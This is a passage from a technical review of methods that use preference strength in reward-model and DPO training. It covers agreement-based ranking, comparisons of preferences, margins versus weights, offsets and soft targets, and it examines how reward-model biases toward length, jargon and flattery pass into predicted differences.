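- Agreement combined all four judgements. A clear preference counted 1 and a slight one 0.5, with opposite preferences cancelling out, and the researchers divided the total by four. They did not group these comparisons.

The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 training runs.

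| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench 2 | Change from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 | – |
| Agreement | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |

Ordering the training pairs by agreement clearly helped. With only 70% of the pairs, the model scored 53.1, slightly more than the Bradley–Terry model trained on all of them. The gain from ordering by stated strength could easily be chance ($p = 0.414$), and ordering by response time did no better than a random order.

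Kaufmann and colleagues think response time failed because the recorded time covers more than the choice itself. MultiPref's annotators also marked strength, judged several categories and gave reasons. Response time had a correlation of only −0.08 with agreement among comparisons by the same annotator, but 0.47 with text length. Controlling for length as well weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05, so part of the little information in the times came from longer texts having slightly weaker preferences. Response time might work better in a task where people only choose, but the experiment does not test that.

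The ResponseRank paper gives two reasons for the small gain from stated strength. The first is that people's reports of how strongly they prefer a response are noisy. The second is that there were only two possible marks, slight and clear, so most rankings could contain no more than one preference of each kind. Because slight preferences were more common, a third of all comparisons had no partner, and ResponseRank treated these as ordinary Bradley–Terry pairs.

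But the comparison between agreement and stated strength is uneven, because the agreement score uses four people's judgements, including their stated strengths, while the other signal uses only one person's grade. The agreement score may do better only because four judgements contain more information than one, so its success does not show that agreement measures strength better than a grade does. Developers who collect one judgement per pair would have to pay for about four times as many judgements to get this signal.

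Kaufmann and colleagues also tried a simpler use of the extra judgements. They trained a Bradley–Terry model to predict a probability based on the agreement score instead of a certain win for one response. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which again could be chance ($p = 0.314$), so the ranking seems to contribute something beyond the additional labels. But the ranking is sensitive to errors in the strength values. When the researchers shuffled half of these values among the comparisons, ResponseRank did worse than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, although rankings of only two comparisons were affected much less.

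The agreement score, like a simple count of votes, can fail to distinguish a weak preference from a divided panel. Four slight preferences for the same response give a score of 0.5, and so do three clear preferences for one response and one clear preference for the other. ResponseRank would treat the overall preference in both pairs as equally strong.

### Asking which preference is stronger

An annotator could also compare two preferences directly and say which is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because people tend to compare things more consistently than they assign numbers to them. MACBETH, a decision analysis method from 1994, likewise builds a scale of value from people's judgements about differences. Such judgements are close to the rankings of differences that Suppes and Winet proved sufficient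 to fix a scale.

The two preferences can come from different prompts. For example, a labeller could say that the preference in the medical pair is stronger than the one in the spelling pair. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof does not cover data with such comparisons.

If $m_s$ is the model's score gap for the stronger preference and $m_w$ its gap for the weaker one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(m_s - \operatorname{sg}[m_w]\big).$$

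The weaker preference's gap thus serves as a margin that the stronger preference's gap should exceed. The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ stands for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat $m_w$ as a fixed number when computing the model's update.

Suppose the gap is 0.8 for the medical pair and 0.5 for the spelling pair. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55. Training could reduce the loss by raising the medical gap or lowering the spelling gap, but it might lower the spelling gap until it became negative, and the model would then prefer the misspelt answer. Holding the spelling gap $m_w$ fixed prevents this, because training can then only raise the medical gap.

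As a side effect, each comparison of two preferences directly trains the model to prefer the winning response only for the stronger preference. If a preference is always the weaker one, the model is never directly trained to prefer its winner. ResponseRank avoids this by ranking every preference above the anchor.

Chittepu and colleagues used this loss in DPO, with the gap between implicit rewards as $m$. Their first version was unstable because nothing limited the gaps, so they kept the weaker preference's gap between 0 and 10 and computed it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

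### Accuracy and strength can pull apart

For their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which AI models had scored every response. They took the difference between the two scores as the reference margin for each pair. The preference with the larger reference margin counted as the stronger one, and the researchers discarded the scores once they had made these labels. They made 120,000 comparisons in each of two ways:

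- In iterative sampling, every preference appeared as the stronger one in two comparisons, each time against a weaker preference.
- In random sampling, the researchers drew two preferences at random and labelled the stronger. Each preference appeared about four times on average, so the strongest preferences trained the model about four times each and the weakest almost never.

The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picked the response with the higher AI score. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and reference margins follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order.

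| Training method | Accuracy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| DPO with reference margins in the loss | 71.9% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The most accurate model had the lowest Pearson correlation. It ordered the pairs by strength about as well as the random-sampling model, but the sizes of its predictions were distorted. Chittepu and colleagues found that iterative sampling made the model more accurate on weak preferences and less accurate on strong ones. Most pairs with a small margin are hard to get right, so getting more of them right can raise accuracy a good deal without improving the predicted sizes.

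It is doubtful that the gain in accuracy came from the strength labels. To test robustness, the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. With half flipped, the labels contained no information about which preference was stronger, yet the accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly. The researchers suggest that the noise keeps the model from fitting weak preferences too closely. The gain may also depend mainly on which pairs iterative sampling selects. Both correlations fell as the noise increased, as one would expect if they depended on correct labels.

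Random sampling improved the correlation modestly. Ordinary DPO, which receives no information about preference strength, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.29 with the reference margins. Adding 120,000 comparisons derived from those margins raised it to 0.36, so the predictions account for about 13% of the variation in the margins. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.40.

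The reference margins are also AI ratings, not measurements of human preference. A higher correlation shows that the model's predictions more closely follow AI ratings of how much better one response is, and human ratings may differ.

Random sampling did better than iterative sampling when the researchers judged the trained models' answers. UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, preferred the answers from random sampling to those from ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for iterative sampling and 61.3% for DPO with the reference margins. UltraRM learned from the same AI ratings as the models it judged, and it agreed with another AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on only 69% of a sample of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a different judge, random sampling also did better than DPO with the reference margins, with a length-corrected win rate of 14.2% compared with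 12.4%.

The advantage looked much larger with only 7,500 pairs. Random sampling with four comparisons for every pair reached a win rate of 77%, while DPO with the reference margins reached 60%. The extra comparisons also quadrupled the training data, so some of the 17-point gap may come from longer training. Chittepu and colleagues checked on the full dataset that a second pass through the data did not let the other methods catch up, but they report no such check for the 7,500 pairs.

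### Comparisons written by an AI model

UltraFeedback's scores make comparisons easy to produce, but a developer who had such scores would not need the comparisons. In a more realistic test, Chittepu and colleagues matched 5,000 response pairs at random and had GPT-4.1-mini choose which pair in each match had the stronger preference. They discarded ties and trained all the methods on the same 5,000 pairs.

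| Training method | Accuracy | Pearson correlation | RewardBench | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62.8% | 0.12 | 73.1 | – |
| DPO with reference margins in the loss | 61.3% | 0.10 | 73.8 | 56.9% |
| DPO with reference margins as pair weights | 64.0% | 0.15 | 73.5 | 50.7% |
| Comparisons by GPT-4.1-mini | 63.0% | 0.14 | 73.6 | 62.2% |

The correlations are far lower than before, including ordinary DPO's, so the smaller dataset probably explains most of the drop. The AI-written comparisons raised the correlation by only about 0.02 over ordinary DPO, and accuracy hardly changed. Multiplying each pair's loss by its reference margin did slightly better on both measures. The methods scored nearly the same on RewardBench.

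The comparisons still gave the highest win rate as judged by UltraRM, by more than five points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, they led DPO with reference margins by only 11.1% to 10.4%, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The method may therefore improve a model's writing even when it barely improves its estimates of preference strength. If so, win rate is a poor measure of how good those estimates are.

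None of the comparisons in these experiments came from people. For each label, a human annotator would have to read two prompts and four responses and decide, for instance, whether the gap between two poems is larger than the gap between two factual answers. People may be less consistent at this than at choosing between two responses to one prompt.

The wording of the question could also affect what the labels measure. The instructions for GPT-4.1-mini defined a stronger preference as one with a large discrepancy between the responses, "meaning the chosen response is clearly better". A labeller who follows this definition might give the spelling pair and the medical pair the same strength, since one response is clearly better in both.

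## How predicted strength enters training

Developers can put the strength of a preference inside the training loss as a margin, or outside it as a pair weight. If $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's and $m$ is the strength, the two losses are

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the two formulas for training reward models. They set $m$ to the human grades in HelpSteer2-Preference, which run from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". A predicted difference can replace the human grade in either formula.

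### Margins and weights push at different times

The slope of the loss, and so the push on the two scores, is $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ with a margin and $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ with a weight. For a pair of strength 3, the pushes are:

| Score gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

A margin of 3 shifts the gradient curve by three units, so a pair with a gap of 4 gets the gradient that the plain loss gives at a gap of 1. A weight of 3 triples the gradient at every gap, but by a gap of 4 the gradient is already small. The two methods therefore give about the same gradient at a gap of 1, while at a gap of 4 the margin gives one five times as large. On badly misranked pairs the weight gives the larger gradient, because the gradient with a margin can never exceed 1.

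A margin also changes what the score gap means. Suppose 73% of judges prefer $A$ to $B$, and every label has strength 3. The weighted loss is still lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of choosing $A$, about 1, because labels favoring $A$ and labels favoring $B$ get the same weight. With the margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.5.

### The HelpSteer2 comparison

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with each loss. They started once from a general language model and once from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores. The table gives the average scores on RewardBench.

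| Starting model | Plain loss | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The weight ranked first from both starting points. Starting from the general model, it raised the score on hard chat from 80.3 to 83.5 and on safety from 90.5 to 93.2, but lowered the score on reasoning from 97.9 to 96.0. The leads are small given that each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. The researchers also tried three learning rates, tested several checkpoints of each run on RewardBench and reported the best, so luck may have affected the order.

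They blame the margin's weaker result on its high loss for some correct predictions. At a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94, and they suggest that the higher loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. It cannot do so on that pair, because lowering the margin loss always widens the gap in the winner's favour. It could only do harm through other pairs that depend on the same parameters. They argue more convincingly that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, and that weighting reduces the relative influence of those labels.

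The advantage did not clearly carry over to DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the plain, margin and weighted versions had length-corrected win rates of 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, all three scored between 52.6 and 52.9. The weighted version did best on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, but the researchers had used that benchmark to choose checkpoints.

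### The gradient of weighted DPO

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the difference model, use the predicted difference to weight each pair's loss. The loss for one pair is $-d^{\alpha} \log \sigma(u)$, where $d$ is the predicted difference between winner and loser, $u$ is the gap between their implicit rewards in DPO, and the exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

The difference model is finished before DPO starts, so $d^{\alpha}$ is a constant. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The frozen copy of the language model does not change either, so the gradient of $u$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Multiplying these gives

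$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\,d^{\alpha}\,\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the language model learns to favor the winner, while $d^{\alpha}$ stays fixed.

The exponent controls how unequal the weights are. With an exponent of 0.5, predicted differences of 0.25 and 4 get weights of 0.5 and 2, so the clearer pair counts four times as much. With an exponent of 1, it counts 16 times as much. An exponent of 0 gives ordinary DPO.

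An exponent of 1 has a mathematical justification that the paper does not mention. Suppose that the language model wrote both responses and that $d$ is the true difference in value. Before the first update, the average of $d$ times the bracket equals twice the gradient of the average value of the model's responses, so the first step goes in the direction that raises this average fastest. Neither condition holds in the experiments, because Alpaca-7B did not write the responses in Anthropic's dialogues, and $d$ estimates choice log-odds, which need not match differences in value.

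The paper's appendix gives a different reason for using weights. It argues that they leave DPO's best solution unchanged and only alter how fast the model learns each pair, so a short training run fits the doubtful pairs less. This would be true if the model could fit every pair independently, but a real model has to compromise between pairs. Weights shift that compromise just as changing how often each pair occurs would.

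### When the prediction contradicts the label

The derivation assumes that $d$ is positive, but $d$ is negative when the difference model ranks the judge's rejected response higher. This happened for 28.5% of pairs from held-out dialogues. The share is probably lower among the pairs used for DPO, because the difference model was trained on them, but it is unlikely to be zero.

With an exponent of 1, a negative $d$ reverses the gradient, and training raises the probability of the response that the judge rejected. The labels have no effect on the first update, because swapping winner and loser changes the sign of both $d$ and the bracket. Later steps are worse than with a flipped label, where the factor scaling the gradient shrinks as the model learns the reversed preference. A negative weight makes that factor grow towards its maximum, and the loss falls without limit.

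With an exponent of 0.5, the formula has no real value when the predicted difference is negative, so the software must follow some other rule. For a predicted difference of −4, using the absolute value would give the judge's label a weight of 2. Setting negative values to zero would drop the pair, and flipping the label would give the opposite preference a weight of 2. Wang and colleagues don't state which rule they used in either the main text or the appendix.

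The choice may matter less than the number of contradictions suggests, because the difference model rarely contradicts the label when its output is large.

### Do weights improve the language model?

To test the weights, which came from reward models, Wang and colleagues trained language models with and without them. Besides DPO, they used RRHF, an earlier offline method with a simpler ranking loss, and KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" mark for each response. Every run started from Alpaca-7B except RRHF on summaries, which started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Three AI judges, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi, then compared answers to 300 prompts and decided by majority vote.

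| Method | Task | Weighted model won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Dialogue | 79.0% | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| RRHF | Summaries | 47.7% | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| DPO | Dialogue | 41.7% | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| DPO | Summaries | 49.7% | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| KTO | Dialogue | 47.0% | 24.0% | 29.0% |

The weighted model won more often in every row, but only the RRHF dialogue result is overwhelming. In that experiment each prompt had six responses, four of them by Alpaca-7B itself, so many of the 15 pairs were probably near ties that the weights could play down. With DPO, the weighted model won 125 to 112 on dialogue and 149 to 127 on summaries, leads that chance could easily produce. The KTO result depends heavily on GPT-3.5, which preferred the weighted model by 46.0% to 10.7%, while the other two judges were almost evenly split.

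Average reward gives somewhat better evidence for weighted DPO. Ordinary DPO raised the answers' average score from −1.068 to −1.010 under a reward model not used in DPO training, and weighted DPO raised it to −0.961. The weights nearly doubled a small gain. Exponents of 0.5 and 1 gave almost identical scores, so the exact spread of the weights seems to matter little. Some of the gain could also come from larger updates overall, if the weights averaged more than 1 and the optimiser did not cancel out the increase in scale. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 would rule this out, but the paper reports no such test.

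The difference model's weights were also compared with those from a reward model. By the AI judges' majority vote, the difference model's weights won 47.2% to 40.2% with DPO and 48.7% to 43.0% with RRHF. The individual judges' results for DPO were much closer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each favoured the difference model by 49.0% to 47.7%, while Kimi favoured the reward model by 44.7% to 43.3%. When $\beta$ was raised from 0.2 to 0.5, GPT-3.5 alone preferred the difference model's version by 45.7% to 35.3%, its largest lead with DPO.

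Three graduate students in computer science also judged 300 prompts, for RRHF only. By majority vote, the difference model won 135 (45%), tied 48 (16%) and lost 117 (39%). If each of the 252 decided prompts had been a coin toss, one side or the other would have led by at least 18 about 28% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that the human test confirms the AI judges' findings, but it is also compatible with no difference. With the same percentages, they would have needed about 900 prompts for a statistically significant result.

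### Offsets in DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) puts the strength into the DPO loss through an offset $\delta$, a margin on the implicit rewards. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(u - \delta)$. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(u)$ is the chance that the winner seems better to a judge who makes random errors. Amini and colleagues prove that $\sigma(u-\delta)$ is the chance that it seems better by more than $\delta$.

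In the main experiments, the offset is the logarithm of the difference between two quality scores. A difference of 4 gives an offset of 1.39, a difference of 1 gives 0, and a difference of 0.25 gives −1.39. A negative offset relaxes the required margin, so training on a near tie changes the language model little, even if the model slightly favours the loser.

The logarithm makes the offset behave much like a weight. For a difference $d$, the push is

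$$\sigma(\log d - u) = \frac{d}{d + e^{u}}.$$

When $u$ is large, the offset's push is almost the same as $d\,\sigma(-u)$, the push from a weight with an exponent of 1. The two differ on misranked pairs, where the offset's push cannot exceed 1.

In one experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier both to provide the training scores and to evaluate the results. They trained models with many values of $\beta$ and identified the best trade-offs, the models that no other model beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, every best trade-off came from training with offsets, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. When they trained a model to avoid toxic text, offsets cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while plain DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, plain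 DPO reduced toxicity nearly as much as training with offsets did.

These tests show that offsets help a language model learn a known score from few pairs. A test on summaries took its offsets from people's ratings on a seven-point scale, which are closer to human preference strength. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at five settings of randomness. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from an even split.

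### Soft targets

Margins and weights keep pushing the winner's score up, however slight the preference. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, give each pair a gap to aim for instead. They turn a quality difference $q$ into a target probability $p = \sigma(\gamma q)$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant, and use the loss

$$-p \log \sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

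The push is $p - \sigma(u)$, which is zero when $u = \gamma q$ and negative when $u$ is larger. So if the implicit gap of a near tie has grown too wide, training narrows it. The table compares the pushes for a near tie, with a predicted difference of 0.25, and a clear pair, with a predicted difference of 4. It omits the common factor $\beta$ and sets $\gamma$ to 1.

| Method | Near tie, $u=0$ | Near tie, $u=2$ | Clear pair, $u=0$ | Clear pair, $u=2$ |
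|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Weight, exponent 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Logarithmic offset | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Soft target | 0.06 | −0.32 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Soft targets suit a difference model well because its output $d$ already estimates log-odds, so $\sigma(d)$ can be used directly as the target. They also need no special rule for cases where $d$ contradicts the human label. If $d$ is −1, the target is 27%, and training moves the language model towards a mild preference for the response the human rejected. The drawback is that the human label then affects training only through the difference model.

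Kim and colleagues took their quality differences from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and from users' votes in SHP, a collection of answers on Reddit. On UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 on MT-Bench with soft targets and 7.40 with plain DPO. On SHP, plain DPO lowered the model's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while soft targets raised it to 7.23. Plain DPO probably lowered the score because it treats every small lead in votes as a certain win, and Reddit votes are a noisy measure of quality.

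Softening the targets does not by itself explain the results. When the researchers gave every UltraFeedback pair the same softened target, the score was only 7.12. In a third pass through the data, plain DPO's implicit gaps widened sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while the soft-target model's gaps stayed moderate and its score rose, as one would expect from a loss that stops widening the gap at a finite value.

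### Filtering by difference

A filter is the crudest kind of weight, giving pairs below a threshold a weight of zero and the rest a weight of one. Kim and colleagues tried it with plain DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Pairs kept | Share of the data | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 7.40 |
| Rating difference above 0 | 94% | 6.93 |
| Above 1 | 58% | 7.03 |
| Above 2 | 35% | 7.07 |

Every filter lowered the score, although Kim and colleagues say that filtering can help with noisy data such as SHP. Removing 6% of the data lowered it more than removing 65% did, so much of the variation is probably chance. If so, the soft targets' lead of 0.13 on the same benchmark is weak evidence too.

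*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) selects new training pairs for a reward model that judges role-playing dialogue. It rates each pair by adding the model's score gap to a measure of how much more likely the model would be to write the winner than the loser. Pairs with a high total go straight into the training set, and pairs with a middling total wait for a later round. For pairs with a low total, another language model makes the loser worse, for example by removing its gestures and tone. The reward model thus trains on pairs that it already separates clearly or that were edited to make the difference clearer, so it gets few examples of subtle differences.

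Fang and colleagues also use the second signal as a margin, so they don't need human grades. They report a 13% improvement in ranking over a Bradley–Terry model, but this figure is for the whole system, including the added data.

### Large differences or small ones

Two methods from 2025 set margins from the language model's own implicit gaps, but they emphasize opposite kinds of pairs. Both build on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the frozen copy, uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, and adds the same fixed margin for all pairs.

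In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise the margin for pairs with a wide gap and lower it for pairs with a narrow one, arguing that narrow gaps often signal unreliable labels. Compared with SimPO, this raised the average of two AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and one Arena-Hard win rate from 44.1 to 47.1 for a Llama model, from 26.9 to 29.0 for Mistral, from 63.6 to 66.6 for Gemma and from 40.2 to 46.0 for Qwen.

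If the method works by playing down wrong labels, its advantage should grow as the labels get worse. Sun, Wu and colleagues tested the Mistral model with some labels flipped at random. The method's advantage over SimPO was 2.1 points with no flips, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20%. The method remained useful with noisy labels, but the test does not support the explanation that its advantage comes from playing down wrong ones.

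Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) do the reverse in *AMaPO*. They compare each pair's gap with the average gap in the same training batch. Pairs above the average get no margin, and pairs below it get one that grows exponentially with the shortfall. They argue that training should focus on pairs the language model ranks wrongly, because further training on pairs it already ranks correctly is wasted. AMaPO also beat SimPO, raising the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.0% to 26.4% for a Llama base model and from 44.7% to 46.1% for the instruction-tuned version.

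When Deng and colleagues stopped setting the margin to zero for well-ranked pairs, the base model's win rate fell to 22.3%, as expected from their argument. But the instruction-tuned model's win rate rose to 48.6%, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. So neither emphasis is best for every model, or even on every benchmark for one model.

A narrow implicit gap can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that the language model has not yet learned to favor the better one. It makes sense to emphasize wide gaps in the first case and narrow gaps in the second. The implicit gap alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but a separate difference model might. Weighted DPO already uses both. Its push, $d^{\alpha}\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, is largest when the difference model predicts a strong preference for one response and the language model does not yet favor that response.

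Emphasizing large predicted differences should therefore help most when small ones mainly reflect noisy labels, as with Reddit votes, or when there are too few pairs to average out the noise, as in the experiments with offsets. Pairs with small differences are the useful ones when the labels are reliable and the language model already handles the obvious cases. Two programs may differ by one character, yet only one of them runs. If a difference model learned from judges who often missed such errors, it would predict a small difference for the pair, and weighted training would give the pair almost no weight.

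## How reward-model biases pass into the predicted difference

A predicted difference can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign because one response is longer, more flattering or more confident than the other. A simple formula shows how this happens. Suppose a reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y) + b(x) + c\,\phi(x,y).$$

Here $v$ is the true value of the response, $b(x)$ is an offset shared by all responses to the prompt, $\phi$ measures a spurious feature such as length, and $c$ is the amount the score rises for each unit of that feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a similar formula, in which the reward is a weighted sum of several features plus a remainder. Subtracting the scores of two responses gives

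$$d(x,A,B) = v(x,A) - v(x,B) + c\,\big[\phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)\big].$$

A reward model that scores every answer to an easy question too highly by the same amount can still predict the right differences, because the offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A bias for or against some feature of a response cancels only if both responses have the same amount of that feature.

Take a response that is better than its rival by 0.4, and a reward model that adds 0.3 for every 100 words.

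| Length of the better response | True difference | Added by the bias | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words longer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 words longer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Same length | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 100 words shorter | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 300 words shorter | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

If a developer multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the predicted difference, pairs whose winner is longer than the loser get more weight. A pair whose winner is 100 words longer gets seven times the weight of a pair whose winner is 100 words shorter, although both winners are better by 0.4. If a dataset has equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, winners and losers have the same average length. After weighting, the winners are 75 words longer on average, so training favours length even though every label is correct. Weighting by the square root of the predicted difference reduces this to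 45 words. With gaps of 300 words, weighting by the predicted difference itself has a worse effect. The prediction is negative for pairs with a shorter winner, which reverses their label, so both kinds of pair push the language model towards the longer response.

Consistency checks on the predictions would not reveal the bias, because differences between reward-model scores are antisymmetric and additive whether or not the scores are biased.

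A longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted, and that part of its advantage belongs to $v$. The coefficient $c$ should measure only the reward for the extra words themselves, but preference data do not separate the two. The coefficient may also depend on the rest of the response. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models extra features of the responses in Anthropic's comparisons: length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether the response was a refusal. The best model's ROC-AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation of chosen and rejected responses) reached 0.84 with these features, while no model had exceeded 0.74 without them. They report that each feature had only a weak effect on its own but combinations mattered. For example, extra length might earn a higher score in an explanation than in a refusal.

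### Learning from a reward model or from people

A difference model can acquire a bias from a reward model or from human labels. If developers train it to predict the gaps between a reward model's scores, it fits those targets best by reproducing the reward model's errors as well. In the example, it would learn to predict 1.3 for the pair whose better response is 300 words longer. More training data would only make it reproduce the errors more accurately.

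Wang and colleagues trained their difference model on human choices instead, so it could not copy the mistakes of a particular reward model. But the model estimates the log-odds that a judge picks one response, and judges have biases too. If they chose as though 100 extra words added 0.1 to a response's value, the correct log-odds for the same pair would be 0.7. A model that gave this figure would predict their choices accurately but overestimate the difference in value.

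The two kinds of error may still overlap. Wang and colleagues trained their difference model and one of their reward models from the same language model on the same labels, so both could have learned the same shortcuts. If they did, agreement between the two models would be weak evidence that a predicted difference is right.

### When one reward model both trains and judges

A bias is hardest to notice when the same reward model is used for training and evaluation. Suppose weighted training makes answers 100 words longer but no better. A reward model that adds 0.3 per 100 words would score them 0.3 higher, which looks the same as a real gain.

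Wang and colleagues' experiments with RRHF come close to this case. A reward model had ranked the six responses to each prompt, so the preference labels did not come from people. The reward model that RRHF uses in training supplied the weights and also scored the finished language models. As a check, Wang and colleagues scored them with a second reward model, which was trained on Anthropic's human labels and was not used in the RRHF training. The table gives average scores for answers written with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step.

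| Language model | Reward model used in training | Held-out reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RRHF | −1.106 | 0.200 |
| RRHF | −0.833 | 0.017 |
| Weighted RRHF, exponent 0.5 | −0.765 | 0.107 |
| Weighted RRHF, exponent 1 | −0.778 | 0.146 |

Every version of RRHF raised the language model's score under the reward model used in training but lowered it under the held-out model, where the weights recovered between half and 70% of the drop. Which exponent scored better also depended on the reward model. The held-out model may have errors too, so its scores don't prove that RRHF did harm, but the difference shows that relying on the training reward model alone could have been misleading. The weighted versions scored higher than plain RRHF under both models, which is better evidence for the weights than either result alone.

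### Five surface features

Three recent studies measured how strongly reward models respond to spurious features. Their results apply directly when the predicted difference is calculated by subtracting one reward-model score from another. None of the studies tested a difference model, so extending their results to one is an inference.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and made two versions of an answer to each, differing mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing the first rewrite with the original answer, because GPT-4o rewrote both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

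The four reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs. On average, they scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

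Not every feature showed a bias. The reward models preferred lists about 90% of the time, but so did people. The models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people did.

The human judgements are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on this measure. The judges reached 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so many of those majorities may have been due to chance, and no model could reliably match majorities that were. Agreement was higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves. The overall share of pairs in which people preferred the longer version is more trustworthy than any single majority, because it averages over about 100 pairs.

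To see where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one response was formatted as a list, it was labelled as the preferred response 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled as preferred 54.4% of the time. Yet people mostly rejected jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary training pairs often comes with other qualities, such as expertise, and a model trained only on the labels cannot separate their effects. A difference model trained on the same labels would have the same problem.

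Comparing two responses side by side doesn't seem to remove these biases. The researchers also showed both versions to three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked which was better. These models preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, and they too differed from human judgement on length and vagueness. They are the closest thing to a difference model in these experiments, though they were not trained as one and only picked the better version, without estimating how much better it was.

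### Biases in stronger reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have tried to remove it from their training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it persists in five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be made longer without becoming wrong. For each problem, they compared an incorrect solution (184 words on average) with a correct one (171 words) and with a padded correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

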